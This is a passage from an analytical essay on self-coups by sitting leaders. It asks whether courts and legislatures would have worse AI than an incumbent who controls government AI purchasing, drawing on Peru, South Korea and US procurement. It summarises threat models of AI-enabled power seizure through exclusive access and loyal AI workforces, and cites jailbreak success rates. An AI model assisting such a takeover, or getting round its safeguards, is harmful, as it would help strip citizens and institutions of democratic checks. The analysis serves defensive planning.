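# Self-coups by leaders who control state computing power and AI purchasing

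## The claim to be tested: that defenders will have the better AI

A self-coup, or *autogolpe*, is an illegal act by a sitting leader against other parts of the state, meant to extend the leader's power or time in office. Suppose that a president sends troops to close the legislature and announces that he will rule by decree. The legislators have perhaps a day to show that the decree is unlawful, assemble a quorum somewhere else, vote the decree down and get word to judges and army officers. Both they and the president have staff who use AI tools for legal research and drafting, but the president's officials manage the contracts for the legislature's tools and can end them. The people who have to stop the president may therefore not have AI as good as his.

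The General Services Administration (GSA), an executive-branch agency that negotiates purchases for the rest of the US federal government, made a contract of this kind in August 2025 with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. It let every eligible agency in the executive, legislative and judicial branches use Claude for up to a year for one dollar (GSA, 2025). Approval for Congress and the judiciary was still pending, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic offers Claude AI to federal agencies for $1* (2025), so the deal may have mattered little to legislators and judges at first. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the head of the GSA's purchasing service said the deal was over, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). On 26 March a federal court paused the order with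 a preliminary injunction, and the GSA restored Anthropic's products to their earlier status (GSA, 2026).

That dispute was about limits on military use of Claude, and nobody was attempting a self-coup. But one decision by the executive branch ended an offer that covered all three branches. Almost four weeks passed before a court paused that decision, which would be too long for a legislature with only a day to act.

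### Self-coups and their neighbours

In an ordinary coup, military officers or other members of the state elite try illegally to oust the leader, as when the Chilean army ousted Salvador Allende in 1973. In a self-coup, the *incumbent* (the head of government or state in office at the time of the attempt) acts against the courts, the legislature or an election. Some well-known lists of coups exclude self-coups. Powell and Thyne (2011), for example, do not classify an event as a coup if the chief executive remained in office.

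Scholars disagree about what counts as a self-coup. Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) applies the term to a freely elected chief executive who suspends the constitution outright and gathers power in one sweep, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, political scientists who compile a dataset of coups, use a broader definition in Asia Times in December 2024. They count any incumbent who takes or sponsors illegal action against others in the regime in order to stay longer or gain power. Their list therefore includes President Yoon Suk Yeol's few hours of martial law in South Korea that month and Donald Trump's pressure on officials to overturn the 2020 US election result. By their count, only about one in five self-coup leaders suspends or annuls the constitution, so Bermeo's test would miss most of their cases. Goldsmith's *Power Grabs from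 the Top* (2024) stresses speed but concedes that self-coups overlap with slower, quasi-legal takeovers. The wider definition is more useful for planning a defence, because a leader who coerces election officials while the constitution stays formally in force needs to be stopped just as much as one who suspends it.

Bermeo calls the slower route *executive aggrandizement*. Elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one at a time, mostly through formally legal steps such as statutes and referendums. In Turkey, a 2010 referendum let the president name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law gave the justice minister control over the board that disciplines judges, and more than three thousand sitting judges lost their posts within six months.

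Chin and Wright do not count President Evo Morales's 2017 change to Bolivia's term limits as a self-coup, because he obtained it constitutionally, with the courts' approval, though they accept that such a change may damage democracy. They do count President Kais Saied's dismissal of Tunisia's parliament and judiciary in July 2021. A court's approval offers little reassurance, however. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, surveyed presidents' attempts to outstay their terms and found that courts mostly validate them. Aggrandizement also affects who gets to use AI, because a leader who has spent years legally placing supporters in the administration may control its purchasing offices before he breaks any law.

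The *defenders* are the courts, legislatures, oversight bodies, agencies and officials whose action or refusal can stop a self-coup. They need help, since more than four in five attempts by elected leaders succeed, according to Chin and Wright's figures.

### What the defenders would be using

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) refers simply to particularly capable general-purpose AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also uses capability as the criterion, sets no fixed threshold for model size or training computing power, and treats the boundary as moving with technical progress. A court that bought a frontier model two years ago and never replaced it no longer has one. Its *lag* is how many months the AI it can use is behind the best in existence.

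Customers usually reach a frontier model over a connection to the developer's or a cloud company's computers, and the supplier can cut that connection. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. Nobody can recall a copy that a parliament has already downloaded. But to run it in an emergency, the parliament needs *compute* (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models) that the executive does not control.

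*Procurement* covers the rules, contracts and catalogues through which a government buys goods and services. US agencies, for example, can order from the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue kept by the General Services Administration (GSA). When the GSA added AI products in August 2025, it said the listing would ensure easy access to AI tools. In February 2026 it removed Anthropic from the catalogue.

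Finally, *safeguards* are measures meant to keep a model from helping with harmful work. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, add further checks when they deploy it and monitor how people use it. A contract can also limit what the customer may do. Users sometimes get past the technical safeguards by writing prompts designed to bypass them, which is called *jailbreaking*. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarises tests in which sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts.

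### The relative-capability argument

The reassuring answer to the legislators' question is that a usurper with weaker AI will lose to defenders who use stronger AI. Call this the *relative-capability argument*. It has four premises:

1. Safeguards keep the best models from helping a usurper.
2. He therefore falls back on a weaker model, most likely an open-weight one.
3. The defenders use the best models.
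4. The difference in capability decides the contest.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) makes an early version of this claim about dangerous uses of AI in general. It argues that whoever invests most in compute keeps producing the strongest models, and can use them against the dangers that arise when weaker models spread. How well this works depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage in a given field, how large the gap is between the leaders' models and the ones that have spread, and the regulatory environment. In August 2025, in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Daniel Filan asked the researcher Tom Davidson why, if powerful AI lets somebody do a bad thing, other people don't use powerful AI to stop him.

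The idea is reasonable against a plotter outside the government, such as a retired general with a few loyal units and no office. He is an ordinary customer to an AI company, which can refuse his requests, notice a pattern in them and close his account, though the jailbreaking figures suggest that premise 1 does not fully hold even against him. If he loses access, he can download an open-weight model, and in November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* put those less than a year behind the leading closed models. Meanwhile, the ministries, courts and police forces that oppose him can buy any AI on sale. Premises 2 and 3 therefore hold fairly well, and they give the defenders a lead of some months.

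If the plotter is the president rather than a general, Premise 2 looks doubtful, because he has no obvious need to fall back on other AI. His staff already hold lawful accounts, and a request for research on emergency powers or a draft of a televised address looks like ordinary government work. Contractual limits last only as long as the customer is willing to accept them. The American dispute began when the Defense Department wanted Anthropic to remove stipulations that limited military use of its technology, as FedScoop reported, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Anthropic did hold to its limits against its own government, but it faced a presidential order against its products a day after Amodei's statement. A government that drops one supplier can also look for another with looser terms.

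Premise 3 has the opposite weakness. Defenders inside the state may get their AI through the incumbent's own administration, as the one-dollar deal shows. Opposition parties, newspapers and law firms buy their own, which helps, but a government can also act on the supplier. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how export controls stopped access to some frontier models in June 2026. Firms that used the models through the major cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the models' supplier had to comply, and certain trusted partners then received exemptions. The paper is about countries that depend on foreign AI, so it is not evidence that a government could lawfully do this to its domestic opponents, but the case does show that a rule binding one supplier can affect all of its customers except those given exemptions.

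Most incumbents are in a weaker position than an American president. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the United States and China hold about 90% of the compute for frontier AI and produced all fifty of the highest-ranked foundation models. A president anywhere else rents frontier AI from abroad, and a foreign supplier or government may cut him off. But he may still control what AI his country's legislature and courts can buy.

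The incumbent could therefore have better AI than the defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) uses a formal model to analyze whether developers should publish their weights. It finds that when privileged actors have substitutes for a restricted model and constrained actors have none, restriction keeps the gap between them wide and release narrows it, though release also gives attackers more capability. In a self-coup, the incumbent would probably have the substitutes. The legislature, rather than the general, would have to rely on an open-weight model and would lag by less than a year, provided it had somewhere to run the model.

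Premise 4 is uncertain whoever the usurper is. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that using a model effectively also takes compute, data, people and workflows. A few months' difference in model quality may not matter to a vote that needs a quorum.

### Why access to the best AI might narrow

All of this concerns models that somebody is willing to sell. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar and published by the research organisation Forethought, considers what happens if the best ones are not for sale. They accept much of the relative-capability argument. If everyone had the AI capabilities that help with seizing power, they write, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because different actors could keep each other in check. They worry about *exclusive access*, where a few people can use AI capabilities that others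 cannot, and they treat AI workforces loyal to one leader as a separate danger. They expect access to narrow both between AI projects and within them.

The first cause of a gap between projects is cost. They cite an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and they compare the industry to a natural monopoly, with enormous upfront investment and a low cost of serving each further customer. The second is automated research, because the first project whose AI can do AI development might pull far ahead of its rivals. The third is the state, which might merge the projects into one for security; a US congressional commission had already called for a Manhattan Project for AI. A front-runner could then extend its lead by buying up chips or lobbying for restrictions on competitors.

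Forethought expects the leading projects to hold back their most powerful capabilities, such as advanced hacking, for safety reasons, and to sell the milder ones only after a delay. In 2025, companies were already using their models internally for months before releasing them. If progress speeds up, a delay of the same few months would leave defenders much further behind in capability.

In 2025, many employees of an AI project could use versions of its models with few safeguards, and the public got a restricted version some months later. The authors think both groups will have less access to the strongest models. They expect companies to restrict capabilities even among their own staff as those capabilities grow more dangerous, while chief executives may exempt themselves and heads of state or military leaders may demand access on national security grounds. Once AI does the research, human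 researchers will no longer need the strongest models, which removes another check. The few people who still have access might also be able to hide how good their AI is. When the authors wrote, no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do.

These are forecasts, and the evidence so far is mixed. In their favour, only three companies had ever led GPQA Diamond, a difficult science benchmark, by April 2025. But seven months later, open-weight models were less than a year behind, which is hard to reconcile with a frontier that is already closing to others. The authors' argument also concerns much stronger AI than existed then. They describe systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, with capabilities "far beyond those we see today".

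Davidson added two qualifications in the AXRP interview. A company has exclusive access to its own models by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene substantially in their development to get it. He also found it much less clear that exclusive access would be enough for a self-coup if the leader did not also have loyal AI systems throughout the army and the government. He did think that an executive who gained control of powerful AI and denied similar AI to his opponents could have a big strategic advantage in the political struggle, which is the relative-capability argument applied in favor of the leader instead of the defenders.

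The purchasing problem is smaller and much more immediate. It requires only an official with authority over a contract, and the AI can be ordinary. Losing a good research tool for a month is different for a legislature from facing a president with sole use of superhuman strategic advice, so evidence about one case should not be used as evidence about the other.

To test whether defenders would have the better AI in a particular country, an analyst first has to identify who must stop a self-coup, how fast they must act, and who controls the purchase of their AI. The next step is to examine the security restrictions and state-owned compute that could give the executive better AI than they have. The analyst can then measure the gap between the executive and the institutions that check it, judge whether that gap would change the outcome, and choose protections that the executive cannot switch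 off.

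## First step: who has to stop a self-coup, and how fast

Past attempts are the best guide to who can stop a self-coup and how long they have. In Peru in April 1992, the judges of the highest courts had four days before the president dismissed them. In South Korea in December 2024, the legislature had a few hours to stop the attempt, and it succeeded.

### Peru, April 1992

Alberto Fujimori won Peru's presidency in a run-off in 1990, with no established party behind him. A run-off can elect a candidate who came second in the first round and lacks a matching share of seats in Congress, and Fujimori had no majority there. He inherited hyperinflation and a war against Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. Cameron (1998), in *Presidential Coups d'État and Regime Change*, describes Fujimori's worsening relations with the leaders of Congress. Fujimori later defended the self-coup as the alternative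 to letting terrorism and a passive state drag the country into chaos.

Peru's Congress passed almost all of Fujimori's legislative agenda in his first two years and even delegated special legislative powers to him, according to Mauceri (1997), *Return of the caudillo*. Opposition to his economic programme grew only in late 1991, when Alan García, a former president, began to rally it. Mauceri thinks the precise reasons for the self-coup remain unclear. A legislature's past cooperation with a president therefore doesn't guarantee that he won't move against it.

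On 5 April 1992 Fujimori announced in a broadcast that he was reorganising the courts and temporarily dissolving Congress. Troops with tanks occupied the Palace of Justice and barred entry, and soldiers closed the legislature, according to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Peru* (1993). The authorities put the presiding officers of both chambers under house arrest and detained other politicians and a journalist. They also sent soldiers to newspapers, magazines, and radio and television stations, and reportedly shut two news agencies.

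A decree then gave all this a legal form. It dissolved Congress, let the executive legislate by decree and suspended the parts of the constitution that conflicted with it. The decree was clearly unlawful, because the constitution allowed a president to dissolve the lower house only by a set procedure and prohibited dissolving the Senate. Congress rejected it and swore in Fujimori's vice president, Máximo San Román, as president, but he never gained control of the state.

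Soldiers also kept the legislators out of their offices, where most of their papers remained. The government withdrew bodyguards from most legislators, leaving them only for those who had expressed support for it. Members received notices to return the pistols that Congress had given them for self-defence. A legislature's computer accounts would be as vulnerable today as those papers were.

Fujimori disabled the courts almost as quickly. On 6 April he announced that he would remove judges. On 8 April he dismissed the Comptroller General, who audits public spending, and suspended most judicial business for ten working days. On 9 April he dismissed thirteen Supreme Court justices and all eight members of the constitutional court. He dismissed another 130 judges and prosecutors on 23 April, under a decree that barred judges from challenging their removal through *amparo*, a petition asking a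 court to protect a constitutional right.

García's wife, Pilar Nores, tried twice to file a petition on his behalf, but security forces stopped her both times. Filing a petition had been enough to suspend the act it challenged, but another decree required a judge to first find an obvious and imminent threat to a constitutional right. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report Nº 48/00* (2000), which concerns Walter Vásquez Vejarano, one of the thirteen dismissed justices, came out eight years after he lost his post.

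Mauceri reports that polls showed overwhelming support for Fujimori's actions. He explains that attacks on the parties, Congress and the courts as corrupt and inefficient were popular because most people saw some truth in them. Any plan that relies on crowds to defend the legislature has to allow for the possibility that the public will side with the president.

The effective pressure came from abroad. The United States suspended aid, debt talks with the International Monetary Fund stopped, and several Latin American governments recalled their ambassadors. Foreign ministers from the Organization of American States (OAS) met on 13 April and sent two missions to Lima. Fujimori had at first proposed to rule by decree and hold occasional plebiscites. At an OAS meeting in the Bahamas on 18 May, 43 days after the broadcast, he promised elections for a constituent congress that would legislate and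 write a new constitution.

That gave Peru a new elected assembly in place of the one Fujimori had closed. The government's alliance won 44 of the 80 seats on 22 November, in an election that García's party boycotted. Nine days earlier, the authorities had uncovered a plot by serving and retired officers to remove Fujimori and restore the old constitution. Voters approved a new constitution in October 1993 with only 52% of the vote. It replaced a two-chamber legislature of 240 members with a single chamber of 120 and allowed presidents to stand for re-election. Fujimori won a second term in 1995 with 64% of the valid vote.

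Foreign pressure therefore worked more slowly than the purge and produced a partial remedy. Weak statistical evidence points the same way. In an analysis he presents as illustrative, Goldsmith finds that foreign economic aid tends to make competitive elections less likely after a self-coup, which suggests that donors who keep paying help the incumbent avoid such elections.

### What Fujimori controlled beforehand

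Fujimori could do so much in four days because he had spent the previous two years building support among business leaders, international lenders and the military command, as Mauceri describes. His administration had also removed the previous government's political appointees throughout the civil service when it took office. Tax revenue rose from just under 5% of GDP in 1989 to 10% in 1992, which gave the executive more money.

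Fujimori's link to the army was Vladimiro Montesinos, a former officer. The army had expelled him on charges of selling secret documents to the United States, and he had then worked as a lawyer for drug dealers. Fujimori made him an adviser and the effective head of the national intelligence service. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, cite a Peruvian analyst's view that Montesinos brought together two weak parties, an army that had lost its prestige and a president with no organisation of his own. *The Dilemmas of Democratization in the Andes* (2022) describes Fujimori's military allies as the most dangerous and ruthless elements of the armed forces.

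The intelligence service had a secret budget that Congress did not supervise and that grew fifty- or sixtyfold between 1990 and 2000. According to a colonel's later testimony to a congressional commission, the Defence Ministry also gave the service $4.4 million in 1992, and contributions from other public bodies brought the extra money to $9.1 million the next year. A legislature that cannot see what the security services spend will struggle to find out what loyalty or equipment they have bought.

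Congress had votes, investigative committees and constitutional authority. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights acknowledged that the committees had helped expose human rights abuses. But the guards at Congress answered to the executive, and Congress had no way to keep soldiers out of its building.

### What it cost to buy the checks

Montesinos left an unusual record of how a government can disable the checks on its power without military force. He asked for signed receipts and contracts from the people he bribed, and he filmed many of the meetings. McMillan and Zoido used this material to compare what he paid judges, politicians and broadcasters. The payments date from 1998 to 2000, when he was working to get Fujimori a third term, so they are evidence about slow aggrandizement and provide little evidence about how Fujimori's self-coup succeeded in April 1992.

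Most of the politicians received between $5,000 and $20,000 a month. Judges on the higher courts mostly got $5,000 to $10,000, two or three times their official salaries. Channel 4, which had the largest television audience, got $1.5 million a month. Channel 2 got $500,000, and its contract let Montesinos review each day's news before it aired. Altogether he spent less than $300,000 a month on a majority in Congress and more than $3 million on television. McMillan and Zoido put the judges' total at about $250,000, which they call a guess because many individual figures are missing.

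They conclude that television was the strongest check, and they give two reasons why its owners were paid so much. First, Montesinos needed every widely watched channel, because any one that refused could expose him, so each owner could hold out for more. He needed only some of the politicians and judges. Fujimori's party had won 51 of the 120 seats in 2000, so ten more votes made a majority, and Montesinos paid twelve members to switch sides and five others to inform on their own parties. Three of the five votes on the Supreme Court were enough to decide a case. Second, television tells citizens what the government has done and lets them know that everyone else has heard it too, which makes protesting less risky for each of them.

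McMillan and Zoido express the argument as a formula. Let V(M, J) be the value of control to Montesinos, where M is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he does not, and J is defined the same way for the judiciary. They argue that V(0, 1) = 0, meaning that controlling the judges is worth nothing while free media can expose it. Controlling the media alone is worth something, and controlling both is worth more, so V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0.

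The zero is hard to reconcile with April 1992, when Fujimori publicly dismissed the judges and gained a great deal by it. Exposure restrains a president only if enough people object to what they learn. The bribes are also an imperfect measure of a check's strength. McMillan and Zoido acknowledge that television owners were richer than judges, but point out that the channels were heavily in debt. Judges were cheap to bribe partly because of a 1995 government reform, which created provisional judges whom the government could dismiss. By 1997, they made up 73% of the judiciary.

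Some of the influence came through ordinary public spending rather than secret payments. Government advertising rose by 52% between 1997 and 1999, making the state Peru's biggest advertiser, and in 1999 the government let media companies work off their tax debts by running public-health advertisements for free. An executive can give more advertising to its friends and withdraw it from its critics, and it can do the same with software contracts.

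Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, refused and lost control of his station. In 1997 the station reported on torture inside the intelligence service and on Montesinos's income. The Interior Ministry then revoked his Peruvian citizenship, without which he could not legally own a channel, and a compliant judge gave control to the minority shareholders. People protested in the streets, and the US House of Representatives condemned the government's actions.

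One small cable channel, Channel N, stayed out of the scheme. It had only tens of thousands of viewers, and it belonged to *El Comercio*, a financially sound newspaper whose owners cared about its reputation. In September 2000 an opposition congressman obtained a tape of Montesinos paying a legislator to change sides. Channel N showed it repeatedly, the bribed channels eventually followed, and the government collapsed. One outlet that the executive could neither bribe nor cut off from funding was enough, but by then Fujimori had been in office for ten years.

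### Four later attempts

Fujimori's self-coup became a template for other presidents, including Jorge Serrano of Guatemala and Boris Yeltsin of Russia, according to *The Dilemmas of Democratization in the Andes*. Serrano's attempt and three more recent ones show how much the time available to stop a self-coup can vary.

| Attempt | What the incumbent did | Who acted against it | How long it took |
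|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala, 25 May 1993 (Jorge Serrano) | Closed Congress, suspended parts of the constitution and called new elections | The constitutional court, the electoral board, part of the army, civic groups and foreign governments | About a week until Serrano lost office |
| Tunisia, July 2021 (Kais Saied) | Dismissed parliament and the judiciary | No defender managed to reverse it | Saied was still in power more than three years later |
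| Peru, 7 December 2022 (Pedro Castillo) | Announced that he was dissolving Congress, with a curfew and an emergency government | Congress, the highest courts, prosecutors, the armed forces and the police | The same day |
| South Korea, 3 December 2024 (Yoon Suk Yeol) | Declared martial law and sent troops to parliament and the election commission | 190 legislators, citizens outside parliament and soldiers who stalled | Six hours until he lifted martial law, 11 days until impeachment, 122 days until removal |

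In Guatemala, Serrano first tried to build a majority with discretionary spending, but legislators kept raising their demands and threatening to impeach him. When he copied Fujimori, the constitutional court challenged the legality of his actions and the electoral board refused to organise the elections he had called. The board's refusal mattered because a president who wants voters to ratify his new powers needs somebody to run the vote, and Serrano could not find anyone. The army divided, and after a week of negotiations the country's human rights ombudsman became interim president.

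In Peru in 1992 and again in 2022, a president announced that he was dissolving Congress, and Congress swore in a vice president to replace him. The soldiers and police obeyed Fujimori in 1992, but in 2022 they sided with Congress, which removed Castillo, and the police arrested him the same day. The presidents differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the army's choice, but it is hard to see how Congress could have won in 1992 without some of the troops.

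Yeltsin dissolved Russia's legislature on 21 September 1993. It resisted for almost two weeks, until its building was shelled on 4 October and its leaders were arrested. Chin and Wright find that most failed self-coups fail because military and party elites defect.

### Seoul, 3 December 2024

The South Korean attempt came closer to success than one would expect from its six-hour duration. The German research institute GIGA (2025) dates the first plans to March 2024. Yoon had already put former pupils of his high school into important posts in the army, police, prosecution service and intelligence service. From July 2024, opposition legislators challenged his choices for defence minister and senior commands, and correctly speculated that he was preparing to declare martial law. But the National Assembly had little power over the armed forces and could not independently review major defence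 policies or purchases.

That night, special forces and military intelligence units went to the National Assembly, the election commission and the building of an online news outlet close to the opposition. The special forces had orders to take the buildings, and the intelligence units had orders to arrest election officials and prominent legislators and to seize election data. The units secured the election commission's offices, but the troops assigned to parliament mobilised late. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed himself rushing to the building and asked citizens to come and defend it. Those who came physically kept soldiers out of the main hall, and some soldiers refused orders or deliberately stalled.

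That let 190 of the 300 legislators get in. All 190 voted to end martial law, including 18 members of Yoon's own party, and he gave up six hours after declaring it. GIGA warns that a less amateurish attempt might have worked, since significant parts of the units on duty obeyed him. The main constraint was getting enough people into the building before the soldiers, which affects how much difference better AI could have made.

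The Cabinet did not stop Yoon. He called eleven of its members to his office shortly before he went on television, and several have testified that he told them his decision without asking for their views (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). He notified nine others too late or not at all. The Supreme Court's majority concluded in November 2026 that a Cabinet meeting could not have constrained him, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*.

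That case concerned Han Duck-soo, the prime minister at the time. The justices voted nine to three that prosecutors had not proved he meant to help Yoon when he proposed the meeting, as KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports, and they sent his case back to a lower court. They let stand a finding that he had examined plans to cut off electricity and water to certain media outlets, according to News' *South Korea's top court overturns ex-Premier Han's 15-year prison sentence* (2026). Those plans are the closest thing in the Korean record to an executive withholding a service that its critics need to operate.

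The courts have taken far longer than the legislature. Parliament impeached Yoon on 14 December 2024, but his security service blocked the first attempt to arrest him, and investigators did not detain him until 15 January 2025. The Constitutional Court removed him from office on 4 April. On 19 February 2026 a court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. The judge found that he had conspired with his defence minister to subvert the constitutional order by sending troops to parliament, according to CNA's *Seoul court upholds ex-president Yoon's election conviction*.

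Yoon has appealed and insists that he used his presidential powers lawfully. Prosecutors want the death penalty, and the appeals court plans to rule on 26 January 2027, according to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*. One of his sentences became final on 9 July 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year term (KSL gives eight) for violating his ministers' right to deliberate, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest. In its November ruling on Han, the court also declared the martial law unconstitutional and illegal, almost two years after legislators had voted it down.

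A leader can keep a large following even after his self-coup fails. JongWon Lee reports in *Not Too Unrealistic a Future of Liberal Democracy* that Yoon's approval rating stayed above 30% afterwards, and that 10 to 15% of South Koreans agreed with calls to reinstate martial law and detain opposition leaders. In January 2025 a mob of his supporters stormed a courthouse and searched for the judge who had approved his detention. Judges who rule against an incumbent may need protection from his supporters as well as from his decrees.

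### How often self-coups succeed

Chin and Wright count 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders between 1945 and December 2024, a third of them in the most recent decade. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. Because at most nine failed, any lesson about what makes a self-coup fail, including those drawn here from Guatemala and Seoul, rests on very few cases.

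Other researchers get very different totals. Goldsmith combined eight international datasets with his own research and verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. Baturo and Tolstrup's *Incumbent takeovers* (2023) uses eleven datasets and original coding to list 495 takeovers by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019. Zhu's doctoral thesis, *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (2024), records 83 attempts between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 (77%) succeeded.

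The totals differ mainly because the researchers count different things. Chin and Wright's figure covers only elected leaders, whereas Goldsmith includes any sitting national leader whose power grab was rapid and illegal. Baturo and Tolstrup study dictatorships as well as democracies and count both slow and sudden expansions of power, so Viktor Orbán's gradual gains in Hungary and Xi Jinping's in China are both relevant to their study. Zhu studies how leaders outstay their terms and counts only unconstitutional attempts to do so.

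Cameron's definition is narrower than any of these. It covers only cases where a president closes the legislature, rules by decree and then holds a referendum or new elections to ratify his wider powers. He found three cases in the 1990s, in Peru, Guatemala and Russia. He excluded Kazakhstan and Belarus, whose presidents went on to lasting dictatorship, because he holds that a self-coup ends with the return of competitive elections. This rule is awkward for planning a defence because it leaves out the worst outcomes.

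Researchers also disagree about individual cases. Chin and Wright include Trump's pressure on officials after the 2020 election, but it would not be a self-coup under Cameron's definition, because Trump neither closed Congress nor ruled by decree. Including it also depends on treating that pressure as illegal, which many Americans dispute. Leaving the case out would barely change the overall success rate, but whether to include it matters more for deciding whom to protect. Around 40% of the attempts in Chin and Wright's data aimed to undermine an election or keep its winner out of office. The defenders in such cases include local election officials who may never think of themselves as guarding against a coup.

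These success rates don't give the odds for a leader picked at random, because leaders choose when to try. Suppose ten presidents want to close their legislatures. Five see that the army would refuse, so they drop the idea. The other five try, and four succeed. The success rate among attempts is 80%, but only four of the ten could have done it. Chin and Wright likewise note that a leader presumably tries only if he expects to win, and they find it very unusual that Yoon apparently acted without the prior support of his party's leaders.

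This also means that a high success rate is poor evidence that defending against self-coups is hopeless, because the statistics may show little of what good defences achieve. A president who decides against a self-coup because his generals would refuse does not appear in any dataset. If every legislature became harder to close, the number of attempts might fall while the success rate stayed at four in five, because the leaders who still tried would be those with the best chances.

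Letting a self-coup succeed and hoping for a recovery looks unwise, though. Zhu compared how countries' scores on Polity V, which rates how democratic a government is, changed after ordinary coups and after leaders illegally extended their own terms. Scores fell sharply after ordinary coups but typically returned to their earlier level within two years. After illegal term extensions, they fell and stayed down for the whole two years.

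### Who has to act, and by when

Fujimori used both routes, and they put pressure on different people. In April 1992 he disabled Congress and the top courts in four days. In his later years he achieved the same result in stages. In 1996 the new Congress reinterpreted the constitution to let him run a third time. The following June, members of the Constitutional Tribunal objected, and Congress unconstitutionally removed them. The bribes to judges and broadcasters came after that. Defenders had years to respond to each of these steps, but there was no single night when everyone could see that it was time to act.

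Leaders often use the slow route to prepare for the fast one. Yoon made his appointments well before December 2024, and Fujimori cultivated the army well before April 1992. A legislature that wants soldiers to be loyal on the night of a self-coup has to examine promotions and secret budgets long before then.

The fast deadlines below come from the cases. The slow ones are rougher estimates, based mostly on Peru after 1992.

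| Defender | What they have to do | In a fast self-coup | In slow aggrandizement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators and their staff | Reach a quorum and vote the decree down | Hours: less than six in Seoul, the same day in Lima in 2022 | Weeks or months for each bill, budget or appointment |
| Officers, soldiers and police | Recognise an unlawful order and refuse or delay it | Minutes to hours | Years, through promotions and postings |
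| Ministers and senior officials | Refuse to sign or carry out orders, and warn others | Minutes to hours; the Korean Cabinet had almost no time | Months, as each order or reform arrives |
| Journalists and broadcasters | Tell citizens and officials what is happening | Hours, before troops reach the newsroom | Years, while keeping their income and licences |
| Constitutional and supreme courts | Rule on the decree and protect people in detention | Days: four in Lima in 1992, about a week in Guatemala | Months for each case |
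| Election authorities | Protect records and refuse to run an unlawful vote | Hours for records, days for a vote | Until the next election or term-limit decision |
| Auditors | Trace money and report unlawful spending | Days: Peru's Comptroller General lasted three | Each budget year |
| Foreign governments and organisations | Suspend aid and set conditions for restoring it | Days to weeks: the OAS met after eight days, and Fujimori promised elections after 43 | Years |
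| Prosecutors and criminal courts | Arrest and try those responsible | Weeks for an arrest, years for a final verdict | Years |

Citizens also belong on this list, though nobody can assign them a task or count on their support. Ministers are probably the weakest group on it, since an incumbent can leave them out of the meeting.

When defenders have hours to stop a self-coup, only the AI tools they already have will help. A slower expansion of executive power gives a court or an auditor time to replace an AI supplier it has lost, but it also gives the executive years to leave them with an older model or keep them from ever getting a good one.

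## Second step: trace who controls the purchase of AI

American civil servants could use Claude in 2025 because a series of offices had approved it, negotiated its price or put it on a platform. Nearly all of those offices belong to the executive branch. The United States is the easiest country in which to trace this process because the lawsuits over the presidential order of February 2026 put much of it on the public record.

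### From the vendor to the user

Security approval comes first. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies that a cloud service is safe enough for government data. In June 2025 the GSA and the Defense Department approved Claude at the highest level for unclassified work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department also vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for classified projects. A new supplier might wait as long, so an agency that loses a cleared supplier has to replace it with one that already has clearance.

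FedRAMP covers executive agencies. Congress and the courts make their own security decisions, but they may well rely on FedRAMP's findings, since few offices have the expertise to test a frontier model themselves.

The supplier then needs a way to sell, such as the GSA's catalogue, the Multiple Award Schedule. The catalogue had sales of more than $52.5 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the GSA. State and local governments can also order from it, so if the GSA removes a supplier, a county election office may lose a convenient way to buy that supplier's AI because of a dispute that doesn't involve the office.

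OneGov is the GSA's name for deals that offer one price across the government. Anthropic charged a dollar, as did OpenAI, whose contract ran until August 2026. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Merve Hickok, 2026) reports that xAI, which makes the model Grok, charged 42 cents per agency for 18 months. A small office may come to rely on a one-dollar tool and have no budget for a replacement.

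Under Anthropic's deal, executive agencies could order Claude from the catalogue, but the GSA told legislative and judicial bodies to buy it through their own *contract vehicles*, the standing contracts under which an institution places orders. Those bodies still depended on the GSA for the price.

Agencies can also use AI without ordering it. In August 2025 the GSA launched USAi, a platform where they can test and use models from several suppliers at no cost. In March 2026 Hickok listed the suppliers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft. But the GSA can switch off a supplier for every user of the platform at once.

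The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets conditions for all of these purchases. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-22, set minimum requirements for buying AI, including independent evaluation. In December 2025, M-26-04 added rules on political neutrality for large language models such as Claude and Grok.

| Point in the chain | Who can stop the purchase | Do Congress and the courts depend on it? |
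|---|---|---|
| Security approval | The GSA and the Defense Department | Not formally, though they may rely on the findings |
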